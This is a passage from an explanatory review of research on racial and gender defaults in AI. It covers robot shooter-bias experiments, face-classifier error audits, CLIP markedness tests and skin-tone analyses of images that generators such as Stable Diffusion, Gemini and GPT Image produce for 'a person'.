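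The experiment most relevant to markedness varied how a system was described. Participants gave less intellectually demanding work to systems described as trained on data from Black and Latino adults than to identical systems described as trained on white people's data or on unspecified data. If they had been concerned that data from only some groups is incomplete, they should have marked down the white-trained system too. Their choices fit a white default, in which people treat an unlabelled system much like a white one and lower their expectations only when told that the data came from another group.

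In an experiment with a contrary result, participants simulated booking a trip to New York and negotiated the hotel price with a chatbot whose avatar was white, Asian or Black. George Washington University's *Black AI Bots Perceived As More Competent and Human* (2023) reports that they rated the Black bots as more competent and more human than the others. University of Georgia's *Racial stereotypes vary in digital interactions* reports that the same participants had repeated the stereotype that Black people are less competent than white people. So stereotypes about people don't automatically carry over to machines. Perhaps it mattered that these participants had dealt with the bot before rating it, whereas those who assigned work to Gamez-Djokic and Waytz's systems had mainly a description to go on.

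### Shooting at dark and light robots

The older experiments concern robots, and most test whether people see a dark robot as Black rather than whether they see AI in general as white. They use a video game that psychologists introduced in 2002. A man appears holding either a gun or something harmless, such as a soda can, and the player has a fraction of a second to decide whether to shoot. American players tend to show what psychologists call shooter bias, meaning they are quicker to shoot armed Black men than armed white men, and quicker to spare unarmed white men than unarmed Black men.

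*Robots and racism* (Bartneck, Yogeeswaran and colleagues, 2018) added pictures of the robot Nao, recoloured with the skin tones of a Black woman and a white woman. Players showed the same bias towards dark robots as towards Black people. Players also gave the robots a race, even though they could choose "does not apply", as Scoop's *Robots and racism research* notes. The ethicist Robert Sparrow, who worked on the study, writes cautiously in *Do robots have race?* that people were willing to identify robots as being of different races "when asked", and he calls for more experiments.

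Other roboticists objected that the experiment had prompted players to think about race. Before the game the players had answered questions about Black and white Americans, and during it they saw human targets mixed in with the robots. Addison, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2019), in *Robots Can Be More Than Black And White*, therefore removed the people and moved every question about the robots' race to the end. The bias persisted among 106 American players, but only when the robots were unarmed. Players took 5 to 8 milliseconds longer to spare a dark robot than a light one, but shot armed robots of either colour equally fast. Afterwards 86% gave the robots a race. Of them, 65% saw the light robot as white, while 47% saw the dark one as Black and 21% saw it as Latino.

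These labels don't resolve Welsh's objection that a white robot suggests race no more than a white fridge does, because the light robot was the colour of a white woman's skin, not white plastic. The experiment also didn't include a robot in a dark colour that no human has, such as navy blue, so the slower reactions could be a response to darkness rather than race.

Addison and colleagues then added a brown robot, along with two other robot models, and ran the game with 312 new players. This time they found no statistically significant bias, but the result (p = 0.073) was just above the usual threshold of 0.05 and doesn't rule one out. A lack of data probably doesn't explain this, because the larger number of players roughly made up for the shorter game. Addison and colleagues note that with human targets, the bias against Black men persists when Latino and Asian men are added to the game.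 Players therefore seem to apply race less firmly to robots than to people.

The new players were also less likely to call the dark Nao Black (28%, down from 47%), while the share who called the light one white stayed about the same, at 66%. Whether a dark robot looks Black apparently depends on which other robots people have just seen. When the game has only two colours, players may be more inclined to divide the robots into Black and white.

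### Choosing a robot for a job

*From Human Bias to Robot Choice* (He, Zhang and Barfield, 2025) offered a wider range of colours. The researchers showed 421 Americans four workplaces without any people and asked them to pick, for each one, from six robots that differed only in colour. Four robots had skin tones taken from a database of photographed faces. The other two, one silver and one teal, were included as colours without a racial meaning.

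| Workplace | Light | Medium | Brown | Dark | Silver or teal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 27.9% | 15.0% | 7.6% | 4.3% | 45.1% |
| Home tutoring | 23.5% | 9.3% | 5.5% | 6.7% | 55.1% |
| Construction site | 8.8% | 7.8% | 11.9% | 19.0% | 52.5% |
| Sports field | 8.1% | 8.1% | 15.2% | 20.0% | 48.7% |

About half of the choices were silver or teal. Random picking would have given those two colours a third, so people preferred robots that didn't look like any human group. Among the skin tones, participants had no general preference for light. They favoured light robots for the hospital and for tutoring, and dark ones for construction and sport, which looks more like job stereotyping than a white default. White participants were less likely than Asian participants to choose a light robot for the hospital (17% against 38%).

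However, the experiment measured people's preferences, not the associations that Gamez-Djokic and Waytz studied. Someone might think of robots as white and still prefer a teal one.

The participants also explained their choices. In *Why That Robot?*, He, Zhang and Barfield (2026) used Google's Gemini to sort 4,146 explanations from this experiment and a second one, after checking its sorting of a sample against that of human coders. Just over half the explanations were practical, such as that white looked cleaner in a hospital or that brown hid the dirt on a building site. Only 1.2% mentioned the identity of the participant or of the people who usually do the job. Another 10% were based on the robot being a machine. Participants who gave this reason mostly chose silver or teal, and some said that robots shouldn't have a race.

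He and his colleagues think the practical reasons hide stereotypes that people don't notice in themselves. But some of the reasons may be true, since brown does hide dirt and a lot of hospital equipment is white. The first experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities, because it didn't include a pair of light and dark robots in colours that human skin never has, such as pale and dark green.

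In the second experiment, He and colleagues showed 617 other Americans the same workplaces with a human worker in the picture. The worker's race either matched a stereotype about the job, as with a Black athlete, or didn't, as with an Asian athlete. Participants chose dark robots for the sports field more often after seeing the Black athlete, and medium-toned robots for tutoring more often after seeing an Asian tutor. This is better evidence than the first experiment because only the worker changed, not the workplace, so dirt and hygiene can't explain the result.

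The odds of choosing a robot that matched the worker were 5.93 times as high when the worker fitted the stereotype as when the worker didn't, but the pictures of workers account for only part of that gap. In the first experiment, before anyone saw a worker, people already chose the colours that matched the stereotypical workers about twice as often as the colours that matched the others, with averages of roughly 17% and 8%.

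Other researchers have found little effect. In 2022 Jaime Banks and Kevin Koban varied a humanoid robot's skin tone and its stereotypically male or female traits. These had "scant influence" on how people stereotyped it, according to Scientific American's *Do robots have a race problem?*. Participants seemed to stereotype it as a robot, a kind of non-human agent. That agrees with the popularity of silver and teal, and with the weak hold of the label "Black" once a brown robot appeared. The shift caused by the pictures of workers is harder to reconcile with this finding, unless people think of robots in racial terms mainly when something reminds them of race.

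Sparrow concedes that the scientific literature "doesn't speak with one voice". He thinks robots have inherited two conflicting histories. In the Czech play that introduced the word in 1920, robots are forced labourers, and he thinks they represent an oppressed and racialised working class. Later science fiction imagined a future of white people in gleaming surroundings, and engineers built machines to match. Observers disagree about Tesla's robot Optimus, which has a white body and a black head. Sparrow reads it as white, while critics of its 2021 unveiling saw blackface and the fantasy of a Black servant. Bartneck himself says that nobody cares about the colour of a washing machine, and he warns against sensationalism.

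### Beyond the United States

The robot experiments by Addison and colleagues and by He and colleagues all used American participants. Lionel Obadia, an anthropologist at the University of Lyon 2 who has observed people with robots in Europe and Asia, told Scientific American that race has not emerged as a significant factor in his fieldwork. He doubts that results from online questionnaires and pictures will hold for real robots in real places. More fundamentally, he thinks the debate relies on American ideas of race, and that findings from the United States can't simply be extended to the rest of the world.

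Gamez-Djokic and Waytz's research also included participants in Japan and India, who, Dolan reports, tended to associate faceless AI with whiteness too. This is evidence that the association isn't limited to America. It also makes self-resemblance an even less likely explanation, since few people in either country are white.

Obadia could fairly reply that asking a Japanese participant for a chatbot's race imposes an American category. A participant in Osaka or Mumbai might also say "white" and mean "Western" or "foreign", since many of the best-known AI companies are American. To tell these meanings apart, an experimenter could offer nationalities as well as races, or ask about a system built by a Japanese or Indian company. If the answers changed with the company's nationality, participants would be judging AI by its makers.

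The Japanese and Indian results don't address Obadia's point about fieldwork, because the technologies had no body and nobody met a robot. But his own evidence has a gap, because an observer who waits for people to bring up race can miss its influence. In the study by He and colleagues, participants hardly ever gave race as a reason for their choices, yet those choices shifted with the race of the worker in the picture.

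## Tests of systems that label faces or match images to words

Before image generators were widely used, researchers tested AI systems for racial bias by giving them photographs of people and examining the labels they produced. Some of these systems guess a person's sex. Others, such as CLIP, match images to text, so researchers can test which faces best match the word "person" on its own.

### Error rates in face analysis

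Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial programs that guess whether a face is male or female: Microsoft's, IBM's, and Face++ from the Chinese company Megvii. The people in two existing test collections were mostly light-skinned (80% in one and 86% in the other), so a program could score well on them and still fail on dark skin. Buolamwini and Gebru assembled a more balanced collection of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and classified their skin on a scale that dermatologists use. The programs got these shares of the faces wrong:

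| Program | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

All three systems made the most errors on darker-skinned women. But Face++ did as well on darker-skinned men as on lighter-skinned men, so it wasn't failing on dark skin in general.

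In 2019 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing*. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% for Microsoft, 4.1% for Face++ and 17.0% for IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women. Public criticism apparently led the companies named in the first audit to improve their products more than the rest of the industry did. IBM stopped offering general-purpose face analysis in 2020 and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire its gender feature, so these error rates are not a guide to current software.

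If engineers had treated light-skinned faces as the normal case, as Kodak did with its film, one would expect an accuracy gap. The old test collections support that explanation, since they served much the same purpose as the Shirley card. But the darker-skinned and lighter-skinned people in a set of photographs may also differ in hairstyle, lighting or expression, and a program may be reacting to those differences. Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, cite a later study, co-written by one of them, which found that bias in the test photographs better explained such errors. Even if neglect caused the whole gap, it would not directly show what image generators treat as the default, because none of the programs tested had to produce a picture of an unspecified person.

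### How CLIP compares a picture with a text

CLIP allows a more direct test, because a researcher can give it a description that leaves race out. CLIP has one network that makes embeddings of pictures and another that makes embeddings of texts. OpenAI trained them together, in batches, on 400 million captioned pictures from the English-language internet. Training moved each picture's embedding closer to that of its own caption and further from those of the other captions in the batch. Words that distinguish one picture from the rest therefore strongly influence what CLIP learns.

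To compare a picture with a text, CLIP measures the angle between their embeddings. If i is the picture's embedding and t is the text's, the score is the cosine of that angle:

cos(i, t) = (i · t) / (|i| |t|)

A score of 1 would mean the two point in exactly the same direction. Photographs of faces typically score 0.2 to 0.3 even with captions that fit them, so the results below depend on small differences.

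OpenAI's CLIP can classify an image by scoring it against a list of captions that the user writes. The highest-scoring caption becomes the label, so the choice of captions can greatly change the outcome. OpenAI's *Evaluating CLIP* (2021) mixed racial labels with others such as "thief", "criminal" and "gorilla", and CLIP put 16.5% of the men and 9.8% of the women into crime-related categories. People under 20 were especially likely to get such labels, but far fewer of them did when the list also included "child".

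### Which faces go without a racial label

Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI*, based a test on the linguistic idea of markedness. They used 86,744 photographs from FairFace, a collection with roughly equal numbers of people from seven racial or ethnic groups. For each photograph, they compared the score for "a photo of a person" with the scores for seven captions that added a race, such as "a photo of a Black person". A face counted as unmarked if the plain caption scored higher than all seven.

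By this measure, 47.9% of white faces were unmarked. The next highest figure was just under 17%, for Middle Eastern people. It was 5% or less for Black and Latino people, and below 1.5% for East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian people. In similar tests, 26.7% of men and 15.2% of women were unmarked for sex, and more than half of people in their thirties were unmarked for age, compared with 6.7% of those over 70.

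Paid annotators assigned FairFace's racial labels by looking at photographs, so the labels may not match how the people pictured describe themselves. This matters less here than in an accuracy test, because Wolfe and Caliskan checked only whether CLIP ranked a caption naming any race above the plain caption, not whether it chose the right race.

In the same study, embeddings of pictures of white people were the least alike, with an average similarity of 0.573, compared with about 0.625 within the East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian groups. This recalls Dyer's point about how varied white people appear. But white people also differ more in hair and eye colour, which could produce the same result even if the system doesn't treat them as the default.

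Hausladen and colleagues later ran a simpler version with one racial caption at a time. For white faces, they compared "a photo of a person" only with "a photo of a white person". They used adults from FairFace and from another collection of real photographs, UTKFace, and also a set of synthetic faces. The plain caption scored higher in these shares of cases:

| Faces | Synthetic | FairFace | UTKFace |
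|---|---|---|---|
| White | 51.2% | 54.1% | 32.6% |
| Black | 1.0% | 3.9% | 2.9% |
| Asian | 0.1% | 3.9% | 4.1% |

Adding the race to the caption improved CLIP's match for nearly every Black or Asian face, but for white faces it helped only about half the time in two collections and two-thirds of the time in the other. This difference between the groups is the evidence for a default, and Waugh noticed the same asymmetry in American texts. The results do not show that "person" is generally the better match for a white face in CLIP, because it matched better only about half the time or less, and choosing randomly between the two captions would give 50%.

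The word "white" itself doesn't seem to explain this result. Captions must often use it for the colour of shirts and walls, which may make it a weak signal of race, but the same is true of "black", and "a photo of a Black person" beat the plain caption almost every time.

The racial asymmetry was just as large in the synthetic faces, so it also can't come from white people smiling more in photographs. The makers of these faces started with 100 random faces and produced six versions of each: a man and a woman who look Asian, two who look Black and two who look white. They kept the pose, lighting and expression the same across the six, apart from small differences in brightness. Hausladen and colleagues found that a smile changed CLIP's judgements of a person's character more than age did, so differences in expression could otherwise have skewed the comparison.

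The result for sex held up less well than the result for race. Women were unmarked slightly more often than men on the synthetic faces (6.6% against 2.9%), men were unmarked more often on UTKFace, and the figure was zero for both on FairFace. Outscoring one caption is easier than outscoring every caption on a list, so the simpler test should have produced higher numbers on FairFace than Wolfe and Caliskan's did. Differences in wording are the most likely reason it didn't, and they evidently matter less for race.

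### Faces halfway between two groups

*Evidence for Hypodescent in Visual Semantic AI* (Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan, 2022) examined how CLIP labels faces that look racially mixed. Hypodescent means assigning people of mixed ancestry to the group with the lower status. The American "one-drop rule", which classified anyone with a Black ancestor as Black, is an extreme case.

The researchers used an image generator to blend photographs of Asian, Black and Latino people with photographs of white people of the same sex. They made 1,000 series of blended images for each of six pairings, and each series had 21 steps, from entirely one face to entirely the other. At every step they compared the score for the caption "a photo of a white person" with the score for the other group's caption. Without bias, each caption should score higher about half the time at the midpoint.

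| Pairing | Minority caption wins at the midpoint (women) | Minority caption wins at the midpoint (men) |
|---|---|---|
| Asian and white | 89.1% | 47.2% |
| Latino and white | 75.8% | 45.2% |
| Black and white | 69.7% | 53.8% |

The pattern was strong for women, slight for Black and white men, and absent for the other men. Psychologists have found that people show it more strongly when judging men, so CLIP did not simply copy human habits. The midpoint is uncertain, because a face halfway between two others in the generator's numbers may not look halfway to a person, and the study didn't ask people to classify the same blends. Part of the original result came from offering only two choices, because when the researchers added the caption "a photo of a mixed race person", it had the highest average score around the middle of the Black and white men's series.

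In CLIP, "white person" is nearly a synonym of "person". As a Black man's face gradually turned into a white man's, the score for "Black person" fell steadily, but the score for "white person" hardly moved and stayed close to the score for "person". Across the six pairings, the "person" score had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.82 with the "white person" score and 0.11 to 0.40 with the scores for the other groups' captions.

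This helps explain both of the other results. If adding "white" barely changes the score, which of the two captions scores higher for a white face is close to chance, as Hausladen and colleagues found. And if the white score stays flat while a face changes, the label depends almost entirely on how far the other group's score has fallen by the midpoint. CLIP could then produce hypodescent without having learned any rule about mixed ancestry.

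The default group is also not necessarily the most favoured one. Wolfe and colleagues measured how close each blended face was to pleasant words such as "love" and unpleasant ones such as "agony". Faces that matched the Black caption better were closer to the unpleasant words, while faces that matched the Asian caption better were closer to the pleasant ones.

### Who counts as American

In *American == White in Multimodal Language-and-Image AI*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) looked for a default that combines race and nationality. They took the title and much of the method from a 2005 psychology paper by Thierry Devos and Mahzarin Banaji, which found that Americans more easily associate American symbols with white faces than with Asian ones. Wolfe and Caliskan tested CLIP and two related models, SLIP and BLIP, on 597 portraits of volunteers who had been recruited in the United States and had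 stated their own race.

BLIP can answer questions about a picture. Asked "Is this person an American?", it answered yes for 96.7% of white volunteers, 68.5% of Black volunteers, 61.1% of Latino volunteers and 2.8% of Asian volunteers. Asked which state the person lived in, it answered "China" for 53% of the Asian volunteers. It placed more than 90% of the Latino volunteers in California or New York, although it had called only 61% of them American.

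World population can't explain BLIP's answers. Most Asian, Black and white people in the world are not American, yet BLIP labeled a majority of the Black group and a majority of the white group American. Some difference between groups would be reasonable, since a plain portrait gives few clues to nationality, but these answers look more like the result of learning from English captions, in which Black people are often American and Asian people often are not.

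Wolfe and Caliskan also argue that the models aren't just reflecting the white majority in the United States. When they matched the portraits to the names of American states, CLIP returned more Black and Asian people than the census would predict. This argument is weak because they put equal numbers of each group into the pool. Random matching errors would push the results towards equal shares, which would overrepresent Black and Asian people relative to the census.

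The captions that BLIP wrote are better evidence than the CLIP tests, because BLIP wasn't asked about race or given a list of labels to choose from. Its captions mentioned race for up to 36.7% of the Asian volunteers and up to 18.3% of the Black volunteers, depending on a setting that controls how varied the wording is, but never for a white volunteer.

In their last experiment, Wolfe and Caliskan generated pictures with VQGAN-CLIP, an early system that changes an image step by step to raise its similarity to a text, as scored by CLIP. They started it from each of the portraits with the text "an American person", and measured the brightness of a small patch of forehead. By the 80th step, the patch had become 35% brighter for Black volunteers, 20.4% for Latino volunteers, 15.7% for white volunteers and 13% for Asian volunteers. After that, the program began adding American flags and bald eagles.

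The direction of the effect fits the claim, but its size is hard to interpret. White faces also became brighter, and by more than Asian ones, so some of the change may come from the program's general habits, which it learned from paintings rather than photographs. A darker forehead also has more room to brighten. Repeating the run with "a person" and with another nationality, then subtracting the result, would help check this, but Wolfe and Caliskan report no such comparison. When they ran the system without a starting portrait, it mostly produced flags, eagles and the word "American", and the people's positions varied too much for them to measure skin tone.

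### From CLIP's scores to a generated picture

Balestri presents the CLIP tests and the audits of generated faces as closely related research. Both concern the same idea, but the markedness test measures which words fit a given face, while an image generator produces a face from words.

CLIP can give different answers depending on how it is used. Wolfe and Caliskan's percentages imply that at least 60% of the unmarked faces in a balanced version of FairFace would be white. But a search for "a photo of a person" would return the pictures with the highest scores for that caption, even if another caption scored higher. Among the synthetic faces in the study by Hausladen and colleagues, Asian women had the highest average score for the plain caption and Black men had the lowest, so a search of those faces would tend to favour Asian women, even though almost none of them were unmarked.

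*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) describes a 2021 test in which Wang and colleagues removed the gendered words from captions and used the remaining text to search for pictures with CLIP. In one collection, about 64% of the results showed men. The natural comparison is the share of men among all the pictures CLIP searched.

The studies by Wolfe and Caliskan, by Wolfe and colleagues and by Hausladen and colleagues are also limited because the only version of CLIP they tested was ViT-B/32. That was a sensible choice in 2022, when ViT-B/32 accounted for more than 98% of CLIP downloads from a popular software library. In *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues tested 43 CLIP models and found that all three model families had learned human-like first impressions from faces. This makes it more likely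 that other versions share the racial asymmetry too, but judging character from a face is a different bias from leaving race unmentioned.

For a generator that uses CLIP, these tests can show which associations its text encoder might pass on. If CLIP relates "person" and "white person" to pictures of faces in nearly the same way, the generator may receive similar input from both. But while VQGAN-CLIP uses CLIP scores to guide its pictures, a model like Stable Diffusion takes only the prompt's embedding from CLIP, and its own training on pictures could strengthen or weaken the default. Some newer generators don't use CLIP to encode the prompt. Qwen-Image, for example, uses a language model that can also process pictures, so a default in its output would need a separate explanation.

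## Who appears when a prompt asks only for "a person"

A text encoder is only one part of an image generator, so the best evidence about a generator's default is the people in its pictures. Early studies of Stable Diffusion compared whole sets of pictures. Later studies use software to guess the race of each face or measure its skin colour.

### Early results on Stable Diffusion

Ghosh and Caliskan gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 the prompt "a front-facing photo of a person", along with 135 variations that added a gender, a continent or one of 27 countries. They generated 50 pictures per prompt and used CLIP to score how similar the pictures for one prompt were to those for another. Each score is an average over all 2,500 pairs.

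The pictures of "a person" were most similar to those of people from the United States (0.77) and Australia (0.74), and least similar to those of people from Ethiopia (0.34) and Papua New Guinea (0.31). By continent, Europe scored 0.71, while Africa and Asia scored a little over 0.4. The gap between "a man" (0.64) and "a woman" (0.59) was much smaller. The paper's title equates a person with a light-skinned Western man, and the evidence is stronger for "Western" than for "man".

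Ghosh and Caliskan chose not to sort the faces by race. They looked through the pictures and described the people in the "person" set as light-skinned, but a similarity score doesn't show how many of the 50 would be seen as white. It can also reflect anything else two sets of pictures share, such as clothes, backgrounds or photographic style.

CLIP is an awkward choice of measure here because it has a racial asymmetry of its own. Ghosh and Caliskan defend the choice on the grounds that Stable Diffusion uses CLIP too, but Stable Diffusion uses only a text encoder, not the network that turns pictures into embeddings. Version 2.1 had also already switched from OpenAI's CLIP to OpenCLIP, according to *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion’s Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones* (Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan, 2025). A better defence is that Ghosh and Caliskan also compared pairs of pictures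 by eye, and their judgements closely matched the scores.

Earlier in 2023, Federico Bianchi and colleagues tested prompts that gave a person a trait or a job but no race. Ghosh and Caliskan recount that the models associated attractiveness with white people and the word "terrorist" with people who had brown or dark skin. Wilson and colleagues add that the prompt "a poor person" also produced people with dark skin. These prompts measure which people a model associates with a word, rather than whom it draws for "a person". The results also show that one added word can change who appears, so a test of the default should use as few words as possible.

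### Two commercial models

Balestri used four prompts, such as "a person, photorealistic", that come close to asking only for "a person". He sent them to Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5 through the companies' APIs, using the versions available in late January 2026. He fixed the picture size, left the other settings at their defaults, and kept every picture.

Balestri labelled the faces with DeepFace, a free face-analysis program. It classified 95.9% of Gemini's faces and 96.9% of GPT Image's as white. It classified the rest of Gemini's faces as Latino (42) or Middle Eastern (23). The margin of sampling error for the white shares is only about one percentage point.

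The prompt's wording strongly affected the sex of the people shown and had some effect on their skin tone. In the table, a higher Monk score means darker skin. The last two columns give the share of faces that are Type III or darker on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (palest) to VI (darkest).

| Prompt | Men, GPT Image | Men, Gemini | Monk score, GPT Image | Monk score, Gemini | Type III or darker, GPT Image | Type III or darker, Gemini |
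|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a human being | 99% | 14% | 3.5 | 4.2 | 11% | 31% |
| a person | 64% | 1% | 3.5 | 5.1 | 6% | 71% |
| an individual | 92% | 10% | 3.9 | 4.5 | 10% | 49% |
| someone | 28% | 1% | 3.4 | 4.5 | 7% | 31% |

GPT Image drew men almost every time for "a human being", but mostly women for "someone". Gemini drew mostly women for all four prompts. Race hardly changed with the wording in either model, and none of the wordings produced a racially mixed set. The racial result is more convincing because the change in gender shows that wording did affect GPT Image's pictures.

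The default person was also young. DeepFace estimated an average age of 26.5 for the people in Gemini's images and 31.7 for those in GPT Image's, and few looked like children or old people.

These figures show a very strong tendency in two models under specific settings. All the prompts were in English and contained "photorealistic", a word that may itself suggest professional portraits or stock photographs. Balestri didn't run the prompts without it. But the tendency extends beyond these two models, since *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men* reports that most of the models it covers also overrepresent white faces.

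Balestri's design can't show whether the default comes from the training pictures, their captions, later tuning or a rewritten prompt, or whether anyone at Google or OpenAI intended it. He suggests that Google may have overcorrected for a male bias, while GPT Image stayed closer to the pictures on the internet. This is a guess, and it doesn't explain why, if Google did adjust the model to make its people more diverse, the adjustment did so little to increase racial diversity.

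### How software measures race and skin tone

DeepFace guesses race from a picture of a face by assigning one label from a short list, even when people would find the face hard to classify. Balestri reports no comparison of these labels with human judgements.

Software can read colours directly from a picture, so skin tone seems more objective. But a brown pixel on a cheek may come from brown skin, a shadow, make-up or warm sunset light. Balestri therefore corrected each picture before measuring it.

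He worked in CIELAB, which describes a colour by its lightness and its positions between green and red and between blue and yellow. Distances between colours in this system roughly match the differences people see. His program first evened out the picture's contrast and blended the result equally with the original. It then took the brightest part of the background as white and shifted all the colours accordingly. Using the background matters because a close-up portrait is mostly skin, and trying to make the whole picture neutral would drain the colour from the face.

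Next, the program located 468 points on the face and used them to isolate the skin, excluding the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and lips and adding the forehead. It sorted the remaining pixels into four groups by colour and averaged the largest groups, so that glare and deep shadow would have little effect. Finally, it matched the average to the nearest colour on each of three published scales.

The best known of these is the Fitzpatrick scale, which Buolamwini and Gebru used for *Gender Shades*. Dermatologists designed it to describe how skin reacts to sunlight, mainly in white patients, and its six types distinguish pale skin much better than dark skin. The Monk scale has ten tones, which the sociologist Ellis Monk chose to cover the world's range of skin colors more evenly. The third scale, PERLA, has eleven tones.

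Other researchers deal with lighting through the prompt. Wilson and colleagues asked for a "neutral background" and "daylight", and Mucher and colleagues asked for pictures in the style of a standard ID photo. This makes the colours easier to compare without altering the pictures afterwards. However, an ordinary user would not type these prompts, and asking for an ID photo might also change who appears.

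No method entirely removes the effect of lighting, camera and background on a person's apparent skin tone. Balestri cites experiments in which these shifted it by more than one step on the Monk scale, and the average difference between his two models was also about one step. His correction, which treats the brightest part of the background as white, should have removed part of any difference in lighting, but it could also introduce errors. If the brightest part is really a dim grey wall, the correction brightens the whole picture, including the face.

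### Darker skin and the label "white"

Gemini's faces were darker than GPT Image's for every prompt and on every scale, yet DeepFace labelled nearly all the faces in both sets white. Both results can be right, because skin tone varies widely within racial groups and, as Wilson and colleagues stress, no tone is found in only one group. DeepFace can also respond to nose shape or hair texture.

Balestri's skin-tone and race figures for Gemini are hard to reconcile. His percentages imply that about 245 of Gemini's 1,600 faces were Type IV or darker, which he describes as medium to dark skin, but DeepFace gave only 65 faces a label other than white. It must therefore have labeled at least about 180 faces with medium or dark skin as white.

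GPT Image's results show the opposite mismatch. DeepFace labelled 38 of its faces Black, but the colour measurement put only four faces in Type IV and none in Types V or VI. So at least 34 of the faces labelled Black were measured as Type III or lighter. Either DeepFace mislabelled many of them or the correction made them too pale. The paper doesn't explain either mismatch.

Balestri partly attributes the darker skin in Gemini's pictures to make-up. Most of the people Gemini draws are women, and these women often wear blush and other warm make-up, which the software counts as skin. If this were the main reason, GPT Image's women should look darker too. But GPT Image drew mostly women only for the prompt "someone", and those pictures had the lightest average skin tone of its four prompts on the Monk scale. Make-up may contribute, but the two models probably also differ in the skin or the lighting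 they draw.

A simple calculation shows how much the mistakes could matter. Let *w* be the share of Gemini's faces that a careful human observer would call white, and suppose that DeepFace recognised all of these correctly but also gave the label "white" to a fraction *f* of the other faces. Then the share it reports is

0.959 = *w* + (1 − *w*)*f*

If DeepFace called half of the non-white faces white (*f* = 0.5), the true share of white faces would still be about 92%. For the true share to match the American figure of about 60%, DeepFace would need to have called about 90% of the non-white faces white. That is hard to believe if those faces were clearly Black or East Asian, but more plausible if most of them were light-brown faces that could belong to someone from Mexico, Lebanon or southern Italy.

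The skin measurements can also be used to set limits on Gemini's white share. Counting all its Type IV, V and VI faces as non-white would lower the share to between 81% and 85%. Counting the Type III faces as non-white too would lower it to just over half, but this surely goes too far, because many white people have Type III skin.

The 96% figure is therefore most reliable as evidence of which groups were missing. DeepFace found no Black or Asian people among Gemini's faces, and the colour measurement put only about 2% of them in the two darkest skin types. The figure is less reliable for distinguishing white faces from Latino or Middle Eastern ones, because observers might disagree about the same face. For GPT Image, the race labels and skin measurements both indicate a pale white default, apart from the few faces labelled Black. Gemini's typical "person" is a young woman, often with tanned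 or light-brown skin, whom DeepFace labels white. It is unclear whether people would also call her white, but this would be easy to test because Balestri has published all 3,200 pictures and anyone could show people a sample.

### What changes when the prompt adds a trait

Wilson and colleagues tested how skin tone in generated pictures changes when a prompt mentions a stigmatised identity. They used a list of 93 such identities from psychology, including illnesses, disabilities, poverty, a criminal record and several ethnic identities. For each identity, they generated 50 pictures with each of three versions of Stable Diffusion, using prompts such as "a photo of a person who has psoriasis" plus instructions about the background and light. They compared these with pictures from prompts that asked for "a person" without mentioning a stigmatised identity.

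The lightness scale runs from 0 (black) to 100 (white). In Stable Diffusion XL, the newest of the three versions, images of "a person" averaged 58.3. Images of people described as working class or poor were darker, averaging 38.1, as were those of Black or African American people, at 32.7. But images of people with less than a high school education (63.3) and disabled people (61.0) were lighter than those of "a person". The average across all the stigmatised identities was 57.4, almost the same as for "a person".

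This is stronger evidence for a link between dark skin and poverty, which Bianchi and colleagues had also found, than for a link between dark skin and stigma in general. Wilson and colleagues emphasise that Stable Diffusion XL made stigmatised people 13.5% darker than version 1.5 did. However, it also made the people in the plain pictures almost 13% darker, so most of the change was not specific to stigmatised people.

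The prompt "a person" also produced more uniform skin tones in the newer version. Wilson and colleagues measured how far each picture's skin tone was from the average for its prompt, using a scale on which people can barely see differences of 5 or less. The typical difference fell from 8.0 in version 1.5 to 4.8 in XL. The default person no longer had very light skin, but the model drew nearly the same skin tone every time.

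Wilson and colleagues count any average of 60 or below as dark skin, which would make Stable Diffusion XL's default person, at 58, dark-skinned. That classification, and its apparent conflict with Ghosh and Caliskan's result, depends heavily on the cutoff. Three collections of photographs of real people averaged between 61.5 and 65.9, even though dark-skinned people are underrepresented in all three. Stable Diffusion XL's average is therefore only a little darker than those of ordinary collections of mostly light-skinned faces, and it doesn't show how many of the people look white.

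A study of beauty found mostly light skin under very different prompts. In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,496 descriptions of men, women and non-binary people, using flattering, unflattering and neutral adjectives for features such as eyes, hair and skin. They gave the descriptions to two image models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and F-Lite, both directly and after having three language models expand each one, which produced 5,984 pictures. Women and non-binary people who often used social media rated 1,200 of the pictures, with three people judging each one.

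Dinkar and colleagues report that 86.5% of the pictures showed people with lighter skin, a figure that apparently comes from the 1,200 rated pictures rather than the full set. It can't be compared directly with Balestri's 96%, because having light skin is not the same as being white. Many of the prompts also hinted at ancestry. The eye colours in the paper's sample template are blue, green, grey, brown and brownish black. Most people with blue, green or grey eyes are white, so a model that draws a man "with bright blue eyes" as light-skinned is following the description. The figure shows that light skin dominates when people ask about looks, but this may be partly due to the prompts themselves.

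Job titles can produce a much more mixed group. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) tested occupation prompts on several generations of Stable Diffusion. On average, white people made up 56% of the pictures for jobs associated with men and 62% for jobs associated with women. The lowest share was 47%, for social workers, and the highest was 69%, for judges. The white share rose slightly between version 1.5 and version 3 Medium.

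These averages are close to the white share of the American population. They don't contradict Balestri's result, because the models and prompts differ, and job titles have their own associations. For example, pictures of engineers, programmers and scientists more often got the label "Asian", which lowered the white share for those jobs. But 96% can't be taken as the share of white people in AI-generated pictures generally.

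### Newer models and chat products

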